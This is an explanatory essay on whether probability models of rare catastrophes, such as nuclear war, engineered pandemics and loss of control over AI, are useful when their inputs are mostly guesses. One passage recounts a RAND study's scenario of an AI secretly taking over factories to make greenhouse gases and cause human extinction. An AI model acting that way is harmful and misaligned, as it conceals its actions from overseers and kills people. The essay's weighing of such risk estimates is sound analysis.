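# Whether quantitative models of rare catastrophes are useful when their inputs are mostly assumptions

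## How an event that has never happened gets a probability

A quantitative model of a rare catastrophe calculates a number such as the yearly probability of a nuclear war, of a pandemic caused by an engineered pathogen, or of people losing control over advanced AI systems. The method comes from engineering. According to the US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), one of the first systematic analyses of this kind dealt with the safety of nuclear power plants in 1975, and the space industry later applied the same techniques to rockets and the Space Shuttle. An engineer can count how often a valve sticks, but nobody can measure the frequency of a global catastrophe this way. The only nuclear attacks in war were those on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, and there has been no known engineered pandemic and no catastrophic loss of control over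 AI. Most of the inputs to a model of such an event are therefore somebody's judgement.

Researchers disagree about whether a model built mostly on assumptions is worth having. Critics hold that its output only restates those assumptions and makes them look better supported than they are. Defenders answer that writing the assumptions down shows where people disagree and which research would matter. Others want numbers but refuse to base a decision on any single probability. The dispute depends on a few mechanisms simple enough to work through by hand.

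### What a model consists of

A formal quantitative model is an explicit set of equations or logical steps that turns numerical inputs, called parameters, into a numerical output. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), for example, Murray, Barrett and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI estimate the yearly damage from a given type of AI-assisted cyberattack. They multiply the number of groups that attempt it, the attempts each group makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds at every step, and the damage that a successful attack does. Splitting a hard question into smaller ones and combining the answers is called decomposition.

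A structural assumption is a choice about which steps, causes and equations a model contains, as opposed to the values put into them. These choices are easy to overlook because often no number represents them. Murray and colleagues note that a model like theirs would normally contain a "leak" term, an allowance for routes to the harm that the modellers left out. They report setting it to zero for simplicity, so their estimate covers only the routes on their diagram. The National Academies committee counts assumptions that nobody has identified, such as that a system will operate as designed, among the serious sources of error in risk analysis.

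Some parameters rest on plenty of data, but most parameters in models of rare catastrophes are assumption-driven, meaning that their values depend more on the modeller's judgement than on the available data. Modellers usually give such a parameter a range instead of a single value. A 90% interval, for example, is a range that the modeller thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

Modelers usually carry the ranges through to the output with Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value for each parameter from its distribution, runs the equations, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a distribution, and the middle 90% of them is the output's 90% interval.

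An interval of this kind can express two kinds of uncertainty. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) explains them with the standard example of a coin. Nobody can predict a single toss of a coin known to be fair, and further study will not help, because the randomness is in the process itself. This is aleatory uncertainty. Someone who does not know whether the coin is fair also has epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which a few hundred tosses would largely remove. In the SaferAI simulation all the variation between runs is epistemic, so a wide output means that the experts do not know the parameters, and its width does not measure how much damage varies from one year to the next.

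### Eighty years without an event

Suppose that an event has a fixed but unknown chance *p* of happening in any one year, that the years are independent, and that the event has not happened in eighty years. The use of a nuclear weapon in war roughly fits this description, since there was none from 1946 to 2025. The observed frequency is zero, but hardly anyone would call the event impossible.

Classical statistics can put an upper bound on the annual probability *p* of an event that has never happened. The chance of *n* years in a row without the event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the Rule of Three. For eighty years without the event, the bound is 3.75% a year, and every value from zero up to that bound remains possible. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, found no acceptable classical treatment of detectors that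 have counted nothing and turned to Bayesian methods.

A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, the probability distribution assigned to a quantity before the data at hand are taken into account. For an unknown probability the convenient choice is a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, explain how to read it: the modeller's background knowledge is worth as much as having seen *a* events in *a* + *b* trials. After *n* real years with *r* events the distribution becomes Beta(*a* + *r*, *b* + *n* − *r*). Its mean, which is the probability of an event next year, is (*a* + *r*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). When nothing has happened this shrinks to

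*a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

The numerator now holds nothing but *a*, and *a* is an assumption. The eighty years enter only below the line.

| Prior | Yearly probability before any data | After 80 event-free years | Chance of at least one event in the next 100 years | Yearly probability if one event had occurred in the 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 1.2% | 55% | 2.4% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 0.6% | 33% | 1.9% |
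| Beta(0.01, 1) | 1% | 0.012% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

From the same record, the highest estimate is a hundred times the lowest. Another 800 quiet years would cut each estimate about tenfold but leave that ratio unchanged. A single event would bring the estimates much closer together, as the last column shows, because the numerators would then be 2, 1.5 and 1.01.

Statisticians have proposed several priors that are meant to be neutral, including the first two in the table. The choice between them seldom matters with ordinary data, but it does when no events have been observed, and Winkler and colleagues conclude that nobody can then call the analysis objective. They add that these priors put half their weight on values of *p* above 50%, which is absurd for the yearly probability of nuclear war. The third prior instead puts 87% of its weight on yearly probabilities below one in a million, so anyone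 who uses it already believes that the event is most likely close to impossible.

The choice between priors also cannot rest on the record alone, because a prior more concentrated near zero always fits a quiet record better. Eighty quiet years had a probability of only 1.2% under the first prior and 95% under the third, and they would be more probable still under a prior even closer to zero, and so on without limit.

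The table also shows why it matters to distinguish ignorance about *p* from randomness. If *p* were known to be exactly 1.2%, the chance of at least one event in a century would be about 71%. If *p* is uncertain but averages 1.2%, the chance is 55%, because *p* may be much lower, which would make a century without an event likely.

Winkler and colleagues recommend putting real knowledge into the prior. In their example, an older contrast agent, a substance that radiologists use, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in its first 167. The Rule of Three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, twelve times the old rate. Winkler and colleagues centre the prior on the old agent's rate, with a 95% chance that the new agent is less than five times as dangerous, and get a mean of 0.022% and an upper bound of 0.11%. The older agent is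 the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how often something of the same kind happens. Loss of control over AI has no comparable predecessor, and people who propose one (past technologies, say, or past encounters between unequal powers) will argue about the choice before they calculate anything.

### What happens when guesses multiply

Modellers can estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened by decomposition, breaking it into the steps that would lead to it, some of which may have been observed. But they then have to multiply several uncertain numbers.

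Take five factors, each with a 90% interval whose top is ten times its bottom, for instance from 1% to 10%. Assume that each is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve; this suits a quantity about which one is unsure by a multiple. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. For independent quantities the variances add, so the widths of the intervals on the log scale add as the root of the sum of their squares. Each factor is one power of ten wide, which gives

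√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = √5 ≈ 2.24 powers of ten.

The product therefore spans a factor of 10^2.24, or about 170. Slob (1994) pointed out in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models* that when the factors are lognormal, this can be worked out on a desk calculator without simulation. The resulting distribution is also skewed, with a mean about 3.4 times its median, so a modeller who reports a single probability has to choose between the two.

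The figure is 170, not the 100,000 that five tenfold ranges multiply to, because the product reaches that far down only if all five factors are low together. With independent errors, this almost never happens. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) makes this point about safety estimates, where multiplying cautious upper values gives a result far more cautious than the analyst intended. In the example, each factor has a 5% chance of exceeding its upper value, but the product has only about one chance in 8,500 of exceeding the product of those values.

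All this assumes that the errors are independent, which they may not be. One pessimistic analyst may have supplied all five numbers, or all five may depend on the same unknown, such as how capable AI systems will be in ten years. If the errors were fully correlated, the widths would add, and the product would span the full factor of 100,000. There is rarely any data on correlation, so the modeller has to make an assumption, which can change the width of the answer by a factor of almost 600.

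Murray and colleagues deal with part of the problem by drawing all parameters in a given run from the same expert, so a consistently pessimistic expert produces a run that is pessimistic throughout. They concede that their model leaves out other links between parameters. For example, more groups would presumably try an attack if it succeeded more often.

Dependence between the steps themselves causes a different error, which shifts the central estimate. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. A candidate who gets through three stages is probably stronger than first thought, so his chances at the fourth are better than even. Silver later acknowledged that the figure was far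 too low.

A modeller who leaves the ranges out and multiplies best guesses can go badly wrong. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) demonstrates this with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. Published estimates of that number span eleven orders of magnitude. The paper's toy version has nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to its midpoint of 0.1 gives a one-in-a-billion chance of intelligent life at a given star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 inhabited ones, and the probability that it is empty is around 4 in 10⁴⁴. Drawing the factors at random from their ranges instead leaves the galaxy empty 21% of the time. Both calculations assume the same average for each factor, but the first treats each factor as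 known to equal its average.

### Where the inputs come from

Event counts stay closest to data, but they also need judgement. A count is informative about the future only if the system that produced it has not changed, and the National Academies committee doubts that one can generally assume this for nuclear weapons. Deciding what counts as one event also takes judgement. The Global Terrorism Database lists thirteen events with radiological weapons, but ten of them are envelopes that one person posted to Japanese government offices over three days. An analyst might count these as ten events, for a total of thirteen, or as one, for a total of four.

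Large catastrophes also lie far outside the range of events that anyone has counted. titotal takes a study of over 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a regular curve, and extends the curve to cover the whole human population. This gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in fifty years. titotal advises against taking that figure seriously, because the curve fits over three orders of magnitude and would have to hold for seven more, and a slight downward bend would cut the result by a factor of a thousand or more. In addition, no observer could have a record of their own species' extinction, however likely it had been. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes this gap, usually called the anthropic shadow.

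When an event has never happened, a modeller can count near misses instead. Beard and colleagues observe that if asteroids of a certain size had a 0.4% chance of striking the Earth each year, a century of records would most likely contain no strike but might well contain some close passes. The modeller can then use geometry to work out how many passes to expect for each hit. Several models of accidental war rely on false alarms of a nuclear attack, for which no such ratio exists. Engineers may have repaired the fault behind an old alarm, or it may still be there, and the modeller has to judge how close the alarm came to starting a war.

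A modeller who uses an analogy borrows data from something similar. Some analogies are close, as when missile crews test delivery systems with inert payloads, which differ from real warheads in well-understood ways. Others are loose enough to support almost any conclusion. To estimate the risk that research on enhanced influenza viruses starts a pandemic, two groups of researchers multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it spreads. According to Beard and colleagues, the groups used the same simple model, but their estimates differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Ron Fouchier, a researcher in one of the groups, argued that past accident rates had to be adjusted for rising safety standards. Such an adjustment is reasonable in principle, but its size is a matter of judgement.

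Expert elicitation is a structured way of getting numerical estimates from specialists. In the version Murray and colleagues follow, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The group discusses the answers, and then each expert estimates again in private. Nine cybersecurity experts took part in the corresponding exercise for the companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). The estimates are tied to data only through the experts' experience, and experts have a good deal of experience with ransomware but none with human extinction.

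A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, quoted by titotal, shows how much a probability estimate can depend on the way the question is asked. College graduates who answered in percentages gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, respondents from the same sample first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then filled in the X in "1-in-X". Their median was 1 in 15 million. These were laypeople, and specialists might be more consistent. But as titotal remarks, people guessing the population of Tanzania can at least draw on what everybody knows about large and small countries, while people guessing the probability of extinction have no similar knowledge to limit their estimates.

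The last source is the modeller's own guess, which is often sensible. For one stage of a ransomware attack, getting malicious code to run on the victim's machines, the SaferAI team put the chance of success at 50%, with an interval from 20% to 90%, and warned that the source material was weak. As a check, they secretly changed three of twelve such estimates and sent the set to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. They had raised the 50% estimate for running malicious code to 85%, and the expert proposed 60%. So the guesses were not arbitrary, but the check relied on a single reviewer who knew that some values might be false and who works in a field where attacks happen every day. Beard and colleagues found that 45% of 66 sources on existential hazards relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to models, data or analytical arguments, and that this was true of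 every source on AI.

### Useful for what, and compared with what

Whether a model built on such inputs is useful depends on its purpose. A regulator may want to enforce a limit, such as the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. This requires a probability that is about right, which the zero-event calculation cannot provide. With a limit of 0.1% a year, the estimate from the same eighty years without an event would meet the limit under one prior and exceed it under the other two. A funder choosing between two projects may need only a ranking that doesn't change when the doubtful inputs are varied. Two people who disagree about the danger may just want to find the parameter on which they differ.

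The usefulness of such a model depends just as much on what decision-makers would use instead. Without it, they might rely on an expert's unaided estimate of the overall probability, a word such as "unlikely", a set of scenarios with no probabilities attached, or a range of probabilities rather than a single one. A model whose parameters rest mostly on assumptions is therefore useful for a stated purpose if it leads to better decisions or a better understanding than the best available alternative would.

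## The case that such models add nothing and mislead

Economists have developed this objection most fully for climate policy, where the US government has used assumption-driven models to justify regulations. These integrated assessment models combine descriptions of the climate and the economy. Their best-known output is the social cost of carbon, which is the damage, in today's dollars, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Regulators can compare that figure with the cost of a rule that cuts emissions. Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, considers the models close to useless for this purpose, and most of his reasons apply equally to models of nuclear war or AI.

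### Arbitrary inputs and invented equations

Most of the damage from a ton emitted today lies decades away, so a modeller has to decide how much a future loss counts now. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, gives the usual formula for this discount rate:

R = δ + ηg

Economic models of climate change often discount future losses at a rate of δ + η*g*, where δ is the rate at which welfare is discounted simply because it comes later, η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person. In his 2007 review of climate policy, Nicholas Stern set δ close to zero on ethical grounds and η to 1. William Nordhaus, who built one of the first of these models, tried to match market data and set δ to 1.5% and η to 2. If consumption per person grows by 2% a year, Stern's discount rate is 2% and Nordhaus's is 5.5%. A loss of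 $100 a century from now then counts as $13.80 today for Stern and 47 cents for Nordhaus.

Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, traces most of the gap between Nordhaus's and Stern's conclusions to their choice of discount rate. Nordhaus arrived at a social cost of carbon of $11 a ton, while Stern's recommendations implied more than $200. Pindyck thinks that varying the discount rate is probably enough to change the estimate in any of the three models the US government used from a few dollars a ton to several hundred. Modellers who already favour a strict or lax climate policy can pick the rate that supports it and present the result as a finding, though Pindyck says they hardly need the model once they have picked the rate.

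The discount rate is at least a visible choice. Pindyck objects even more to the damage function, the equation that turns warming into lost output. Nordhaus's model multiplies output by

L = 1 / (1 + π₁T + π₂T²),

where *T* is the warming in degrees Celsius and π₁ and π₂ are parameters. According to Pindyck, modellers made this equation up. No theory calls for a square, and no data show what five degrees of warming would do to an economy over several decades. Modellers choose the parameters to give losses of a few per cent at two to four degrees, in line with common opinion. Some have justified those losses by citing a 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which had taken its own figures from a survey of such models.

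The choice of equation matters little for mild warming and a great deal for a catastrophe. If four degrees of warming costs 4% of output and the π₁ term is left out, the loss at three degrees is 2.3% with the squared equation and 1.7% with a cubed one. That difference would be very hard to detect in real economies. At seven degrees the losses are 11% and 18%, and at ten degrees they are 21% and 39%.

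Monte Carlo simulation does not fix this. A modeller who is unsure of the parameter might let the loss at four degrees vary between 2% and 6% and run the squared equation thousands of times. The loss at seven degrees would then range from 6% to 16%. The cubed equation's central estimate of 18% falls outside that range because every run used the squared equation. This is why Pindyck says that simulation "would buy us nothing". The modeller could let the exponent vary too, but would then need a probability distribution for it, with no better evidence to base it on. The shape of a distribution also matters. Pindyck fitted three plausible distributions of future warming with the same mean and variance, and they implied very different amounts that society should pay to prevent it.

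These gaps matter especially for climate policy. Pindyck argues that the main reason for drastic cuts in emissions is the chance of a catastrophe, but modellers have tuned their equations to mild warming. The physics of extreme warming is also uncertain. Climate feedbacks multiply the initial warming by 1/(1 − *f*), where *f* is their combined strength. The multiplier is 2.5 if *f* is 0.6, 5 if it is 0.8, and 10 if it is 0.9, so a modest error in *f* can turn a manageable outcome into a disastrous one. Pindyck grants that climate scientists can at least use evidence to debate *f*, but he sees no comparable evidence for the economic damage.

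Pindyck also argues that the models mislead. His example is the "Limits to Growth" debate of the 1970s, when computer simulations appeared to show that the world would soon run out of natural resources and grow poor. The simulations amounted to a few assumptions with growth rates attached, and they ignored that rising prices lead people to use less of a resource and find substitutes. Pindyck believes people trusted the results because it took a computer to produce them. He supports this psychological claim with examples rather than experiments.

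What Pindyck proposes instead is a smaller model. Ask experts for the probabilities of a few disasters fifty years from now, for instance a 20% chance of losing 10% of GDP, a 10% chance of losing 30%, and a 5% chance of losing 50%. The expected loss is

0.2 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% + 0.05 × 50% = 7.5% of GDP.

Dividing the present value of this loss by the emission cuts needed to avoid the disasters gives a rough social cost of carbon. Pindyck likens the method to Cold War estimates of the risk of nuclear war, which also had no data behind them but which he considers useful for judging arms control agreements. He acknowledges that his calculation is also a model and that its result still depends on the discount rate. He accepts putting guessed probabilities into a formula, but objects to hiding them in a system of equations that few readers can check and to claiming that the output is more than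 opinion.

### Agencies that need a number anyway

The economists Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock reply in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2017) that a government cannot avoid choosing a figure. They point out that an agency that leaves climate damage out of a cost-benefit analysis has valued it at zero, and that there is overwhelming evidence that zero is wrong. In 2006, the US agency that sets fuel economy standards left climate damage out, arguing that the published estimates varied too widely. A federal appeals court ruled in 2008 that this was arbitrary. The agency then used $7 a ton, the average of $14 for worldwide damage and zero for damage to the United States. Later that year it used $33 for worldwide damage, while the Environmental Protection Agency used the same survey of studies to arrive at $40 or $68, depending on the discount rate.

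Officials improvise like this when they have no agreed model, and it is hard to call that better than using one. In 2010 a federal working group replaced the improvised figures with a common procedure. For each of three discount rates, it ran three models under five economic scenarios, 10,000 times each, and pooled the 150,000 results. Its 2016 update put the cost of a ton emitted in 2020 at $12 with a discount rate of 5%, $42 at 3% and $62 at 2.5%. The group published these figures side by side, so anyone could see how much depended on the rate. But one of the three models gave consistently lower damage than the others, and the group weighted all three equally without explaining the difference.

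Metcalf and Stock also reproduce US National Research Council estimates that count against Pindyck's claim that the model is nearly irrelevant once the discount rate is fixed. The estimates run from $1 to $100 a ton. Lowering the discount rate from 4.5% to 1.5% multiplies the result by ten, but so does switching from low to higher assumptions about damage. The wide range supports Pindyck's view that nobody can name a reliable figure. But it comes from two identifiable disputes, over the discount rate and over damage, which readers could not tell from the $1 and $100 figures alone.

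Pindyck's own proposal, expert judgement, does poorly by the standards that matter to an agency. In *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy*, Metcalf and Stock (2015) want a method that outsiders can replicate, that shows researchers which questions to work on, and that a court will not find arbitrary. They conclude that each of the five alternatives they examined, including expert judgement, fails several of these tests. If a panel simply announces probabilities, people can see the numbers but cannot check how its members reached them.

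The two sides agree more about the evidence than their conclusions suggest. Metcalf and Stock concede that 35 years of research had hardly narrowed the estimates of how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide, and they expect the dispute over discount rates to continue. They are more hopeful about research on damage, though the data cover only the small amount of warming so far. They report that the energy researcher John Weyant attributes the uncertainty more to the state of knowledge than to the models. Weyant's *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change* (2017) also describes a more detailed type of model, which can trace the effects of climate change without adding them all up into one sum of money. Pindyck's criticism of damage functions is much weaker against such a model, because it does not need a damage function.

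In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the working group by executive order and withdrew its estimates. By Metcalf and Stock's reasoning, an agency that responds by leaving climate damage out of its analyses is again valuing that damage at zero.

### No reference class and no theory

Climate economists can draw on some physics and a century of temperature records. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that forecasters of human extinction by AI have nothing similar. Their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, starts from the liberal democratic principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans the open release of AI models, for example, burdens particular companies and users and owes them a justification.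 If it relies on a probability, it must be able to explain where the probability came from. They republished the essay in October 2026 because they considered the newer estimates no more rigorous than the old ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic. One is to count similar cases, as car insurers do. They accept that no reference class is perfect, and say an insurer's estimate might shift by 20% with the choice of data, which is good enough for selling insurance. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor say we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

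A forecaster could also deduce the probability from a theory. This works for asteroids, and Narayanan and Kapoor make an explicit exception for them. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to rare large ones, and they can use physics to estimate how large an impact must be to cause a global catastrophe. But AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and there is no accepted theory of either.

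That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median probability of 3% for extinction by AI before 2100, and forecasters with strong track records on other questions gave 0.38%. The 75th-percentile estimate among the specialists was at least a hundred times the 25th-percentile estimate among the forecasters. The participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, and few changed their minds. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), thinks such a spread suggests that "we are clueless". But she also thinks the lower estimates are probably closer to the truth, which is hard to judge without some view of the probability.

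*We're all going to die?* takes a milder position. It accepts putting a percentage on such a threat as long as everyone understands that the number expresses a degree of confidence, unlike the odds of a lottery. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that policymakers will keep this in mind. They worry especially about officials who multiply the probability by the number of lives at stake. With eight billion people, 3% comes to 240 million expected deaths and 0.38% to 30 million. Either figure would justify enormous costs, so an official who accepts the multiplication hardly needs to ask which group of forecasters is right.

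### Can a track record replace an explanation?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record does not justify trusting a forecaster's unexplained estimates of rare events, because nobody could detect a forecaster who always overestimates them. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two differ on only one question in a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that identifying the better forecaster with 95% confidence would take around a hundred million questions under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

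Those totals are so high because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, so luck in which events happen affects their scores far more than the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. If all the questions are about events with true probabilities below 1%, roughly 1,000 are enough. It would take even fewer to detect forecasters who assign 1% to one-in-a-million events. By the Rule of Three, if 1% were correct, there would be only a 5% chance that none of 300 such events would happen.

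So overestimation of rare events is detectable in principle, if there are enough rare events to ask about. But no score can establish whether skill on those questions carries over to predicting an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor also make this argument, the better of their two, with the example of someone who predicts elections very well and then announces that aliens will land within a year.

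Some forecasters are trying to narrow that gap. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. In it, AI systems estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest loss below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. People will be able to check the forecasts of smaller losses, which Harford suggests may tell us something about the larger risks. That would be real progress, but someone still has to extrapolate from a thousand deaths to hundreds of millions, much as titotal did with terrorist attacks before advising readers not to take the answer seriously. A company that prevents small failures may also be unprepared for a large one that happens in a different way.

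A more general reply is that governments often have to act on poor probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials behind their warning against the launch. The paper argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, there is no alternative to rough expert judgements. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. For the same reason, they discuss at length why forecasters might overestimate the risk and leave out why they might underestimate it.

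Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that are helpful even if the risk is negligible, and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a sensible policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high. This is a good reply, because a claim that a policy increases a risk is quantitative even without a number in it, and needs the same kind of support as a numerical estimate.

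Another reader objected that a single probability of catastrophe mixes up the danger with what people do about it. If everyone were sure that a large asteroid would be deflected, the probability of extinction by asteroid would be almost zero, but that would not justify cancelling the deflection programme. With asteroids, one can at least calculate the risk if nobody acts. AI has no such baseline, because people build it, and making it controllable is part of making a useful product. A model meant to guide policy therefore needs separate probabilities of catastrophe with and without the policy.

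Narayanan and Kapoor argue only that these particular extinction forecasts cannot justify coercive public policy now. They do not object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events, or to companies or academics using such forecasts. They support forecasts of more measurable things, such as AI's effects on the economy, and Narayanan advises a panel that produces them. They also allow that extinction forecasts could one day become reliable, though they don't expect it. Their argument does not show that an explicit model would be useless for finding out why the specialists said 3% and the forecasters 0.38%.

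### Errors in the structure

Two critics writing in Breakthrough Journal have a similar suspicion, drawn from environmental debates. They claim no special knowledge of AI, but they have spent much of their careers on predictions of ecological disaster, and they advise examining the supposed pathway to catastrophe and the assumptions behind each precise-looking claim. They apply this to a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, of how AI might cause human extinction. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads. It considered extinction by deliberate heating of the climate plausible, because an AI might secretly manufacture huge quantities of potent greenhouse gases. The critics ask why an AI able to take over factories for that purpose could not use them to make more warheads.

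The study held the number of warheads fixed but let the amount of gas grow, and its conclusion depends on that difference. Varying the numbers inside each scenario would not reveal this structural assumption. But as the critique describes it, the study's conclusion was a judgment about what is plausible, not a probability. People who reason in words make the same kind of mistake, so avoiding numbers would not have prevented it. The critics found it by comparing the steps of two scenarios, which is easier when the steps are written down.

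### When the model itself may be wrong

A mistake of this kind can matter more than anything in the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start with a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The authors of such a report have really estimated the probability of the catastrophe *if their argument is sound*. Write X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument. The full probability is then

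P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the argument has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. The first term, for a sound argument, is about one in a billion. The second, for a flawed one, is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is therefore about a thousand times the figure in the report, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

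The chance that the report is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though such a mistake can kill. Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors into three kinds: the background theory may be inadequate, the model may be a poor application of it, or someone may have miscalculated. Even if the theory, the model and the calculation each have a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 3 in 1,000.

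The correction matters only when the model's own figure is very low, as the same two guesses show when applied to other estimates:

| Probability according to the model | Probability allowing for a flaw | Share of the total due to a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million | 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 9.99% | 0.001% |

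Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flaw in a model could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. But an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so correcting nearly any error raises it. Correcting errors lowers very high estimates for the same reason.

The argument arose partly from fears that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. *These are not the probabilities you are looking for* gives the official estimate of the chance that it would do so by creating a particle called a strangelet, which was about 1 in 50 million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster involving black holes. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number like that. The physicist may well have been right that the danger was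 negligible, but the reason to believe it must be that the argument is probably sound and that disaster would be unlikely even if it weren't. Ord and colleagues concluded that the risk was larger than the official estimates, but not that it was large.

Their correction has the same weakness, because it also relies on guesses. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total falls from about one in a million to two in a billion. Most models of AI or nuclear catastrophe give estimates well above one in a million, but their chance of a serious flaw is also far greater than one in a thousand. Suppose a model gives 3% and its user thinks there is a 50% chance that it is badly wrong. A user who would otherwise believe 0.1% gets a combined probability of about 1.6%, while one who would otherwise believe 20% gets 11.5%. Most of the difference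 between these two users comes from what they believed before they saw the model, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean when they say that forecasts of this kind end up as guesses.

Additional independent evidence can reduce the problem. Suppose two separate arguments each give a probability of one in a billion, and each has one chance in a thousand of being flawed. The chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total probability in Ord and colleagues' example drops to about two in a billion. A regulator enforcing the aviation limit of one failure in a billion flight hours should therefore not rely on a single calculation, however careful. Independence is much harder to get for catastrophes that have never happened. If the same few experts supplied the inputs to two models, or if both modellers overlooked the same way a catastrophe could occur, agreement between the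 models is weak evidence that either is right.

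## The case that models help even when their numbers are guesses

People who reject a model of a rare catastrophe still have to decide how much to worry about the catastrophe. Joshua Epstein, who simulates epidemics and ancient societies on computers, bases his defence of modelling on this in *Why Model?* (2008). He argues that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is already running a model in their head, but its assumptions are hidden and nobody has checked whether they fit together. In his view, people can only choose between an implicit model and an explicit one, so he responds to critics who ask whether he can validate his model by asking the same about theirs.

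### Deciding without a model

The argument also applies to decisions not to act. Suppose a government turns down a programme that costs $50 million a year and would halve the yearly chance of a pandemic costing $1 trillion. The programme is worth its price if that chance is above 1 in 10,000, because halving it would then save more than $50 million a year in expected losses. A minister who turns the programme down as poor value is acting as if the chance were lower than that, even if nobody in the ministry has written down an estimate.

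But an outsider can't work out the minister's beliefs from the decision alone, because the minister may doubt that the programme would halve the risk or may object to it on principle. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against restricting AI is partly an objection on principle, since their rule that a state must justify limits on people's freedom does not depend on an estimate of the danger. Some people decline to act without weighing the risk at all, but the consequences of declining still depend on it.

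Sometimes no cautious option suits every view of the risk. For example, someone who wants to work on AI policy might go straight into state politics if they expect very capable systems within five years, but would do better to spend a decade gaining expertise if they expect them in thirty. A compromise between the two plans may work badly on either timeline. Even weak evidence about which timeline is more likely would then be useful, though a forecast provides it only if it does better than chance.

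Epstein's argument also doesn't show that the explicit model is more accurate. An experienced doctor's hunch about an outbreak may reflect hundreds of cases that she could never put into equations. Nobody has that kind of experience with human extinction, which is a reason to trust both hunches about it and the numbers experts supply to a model less.

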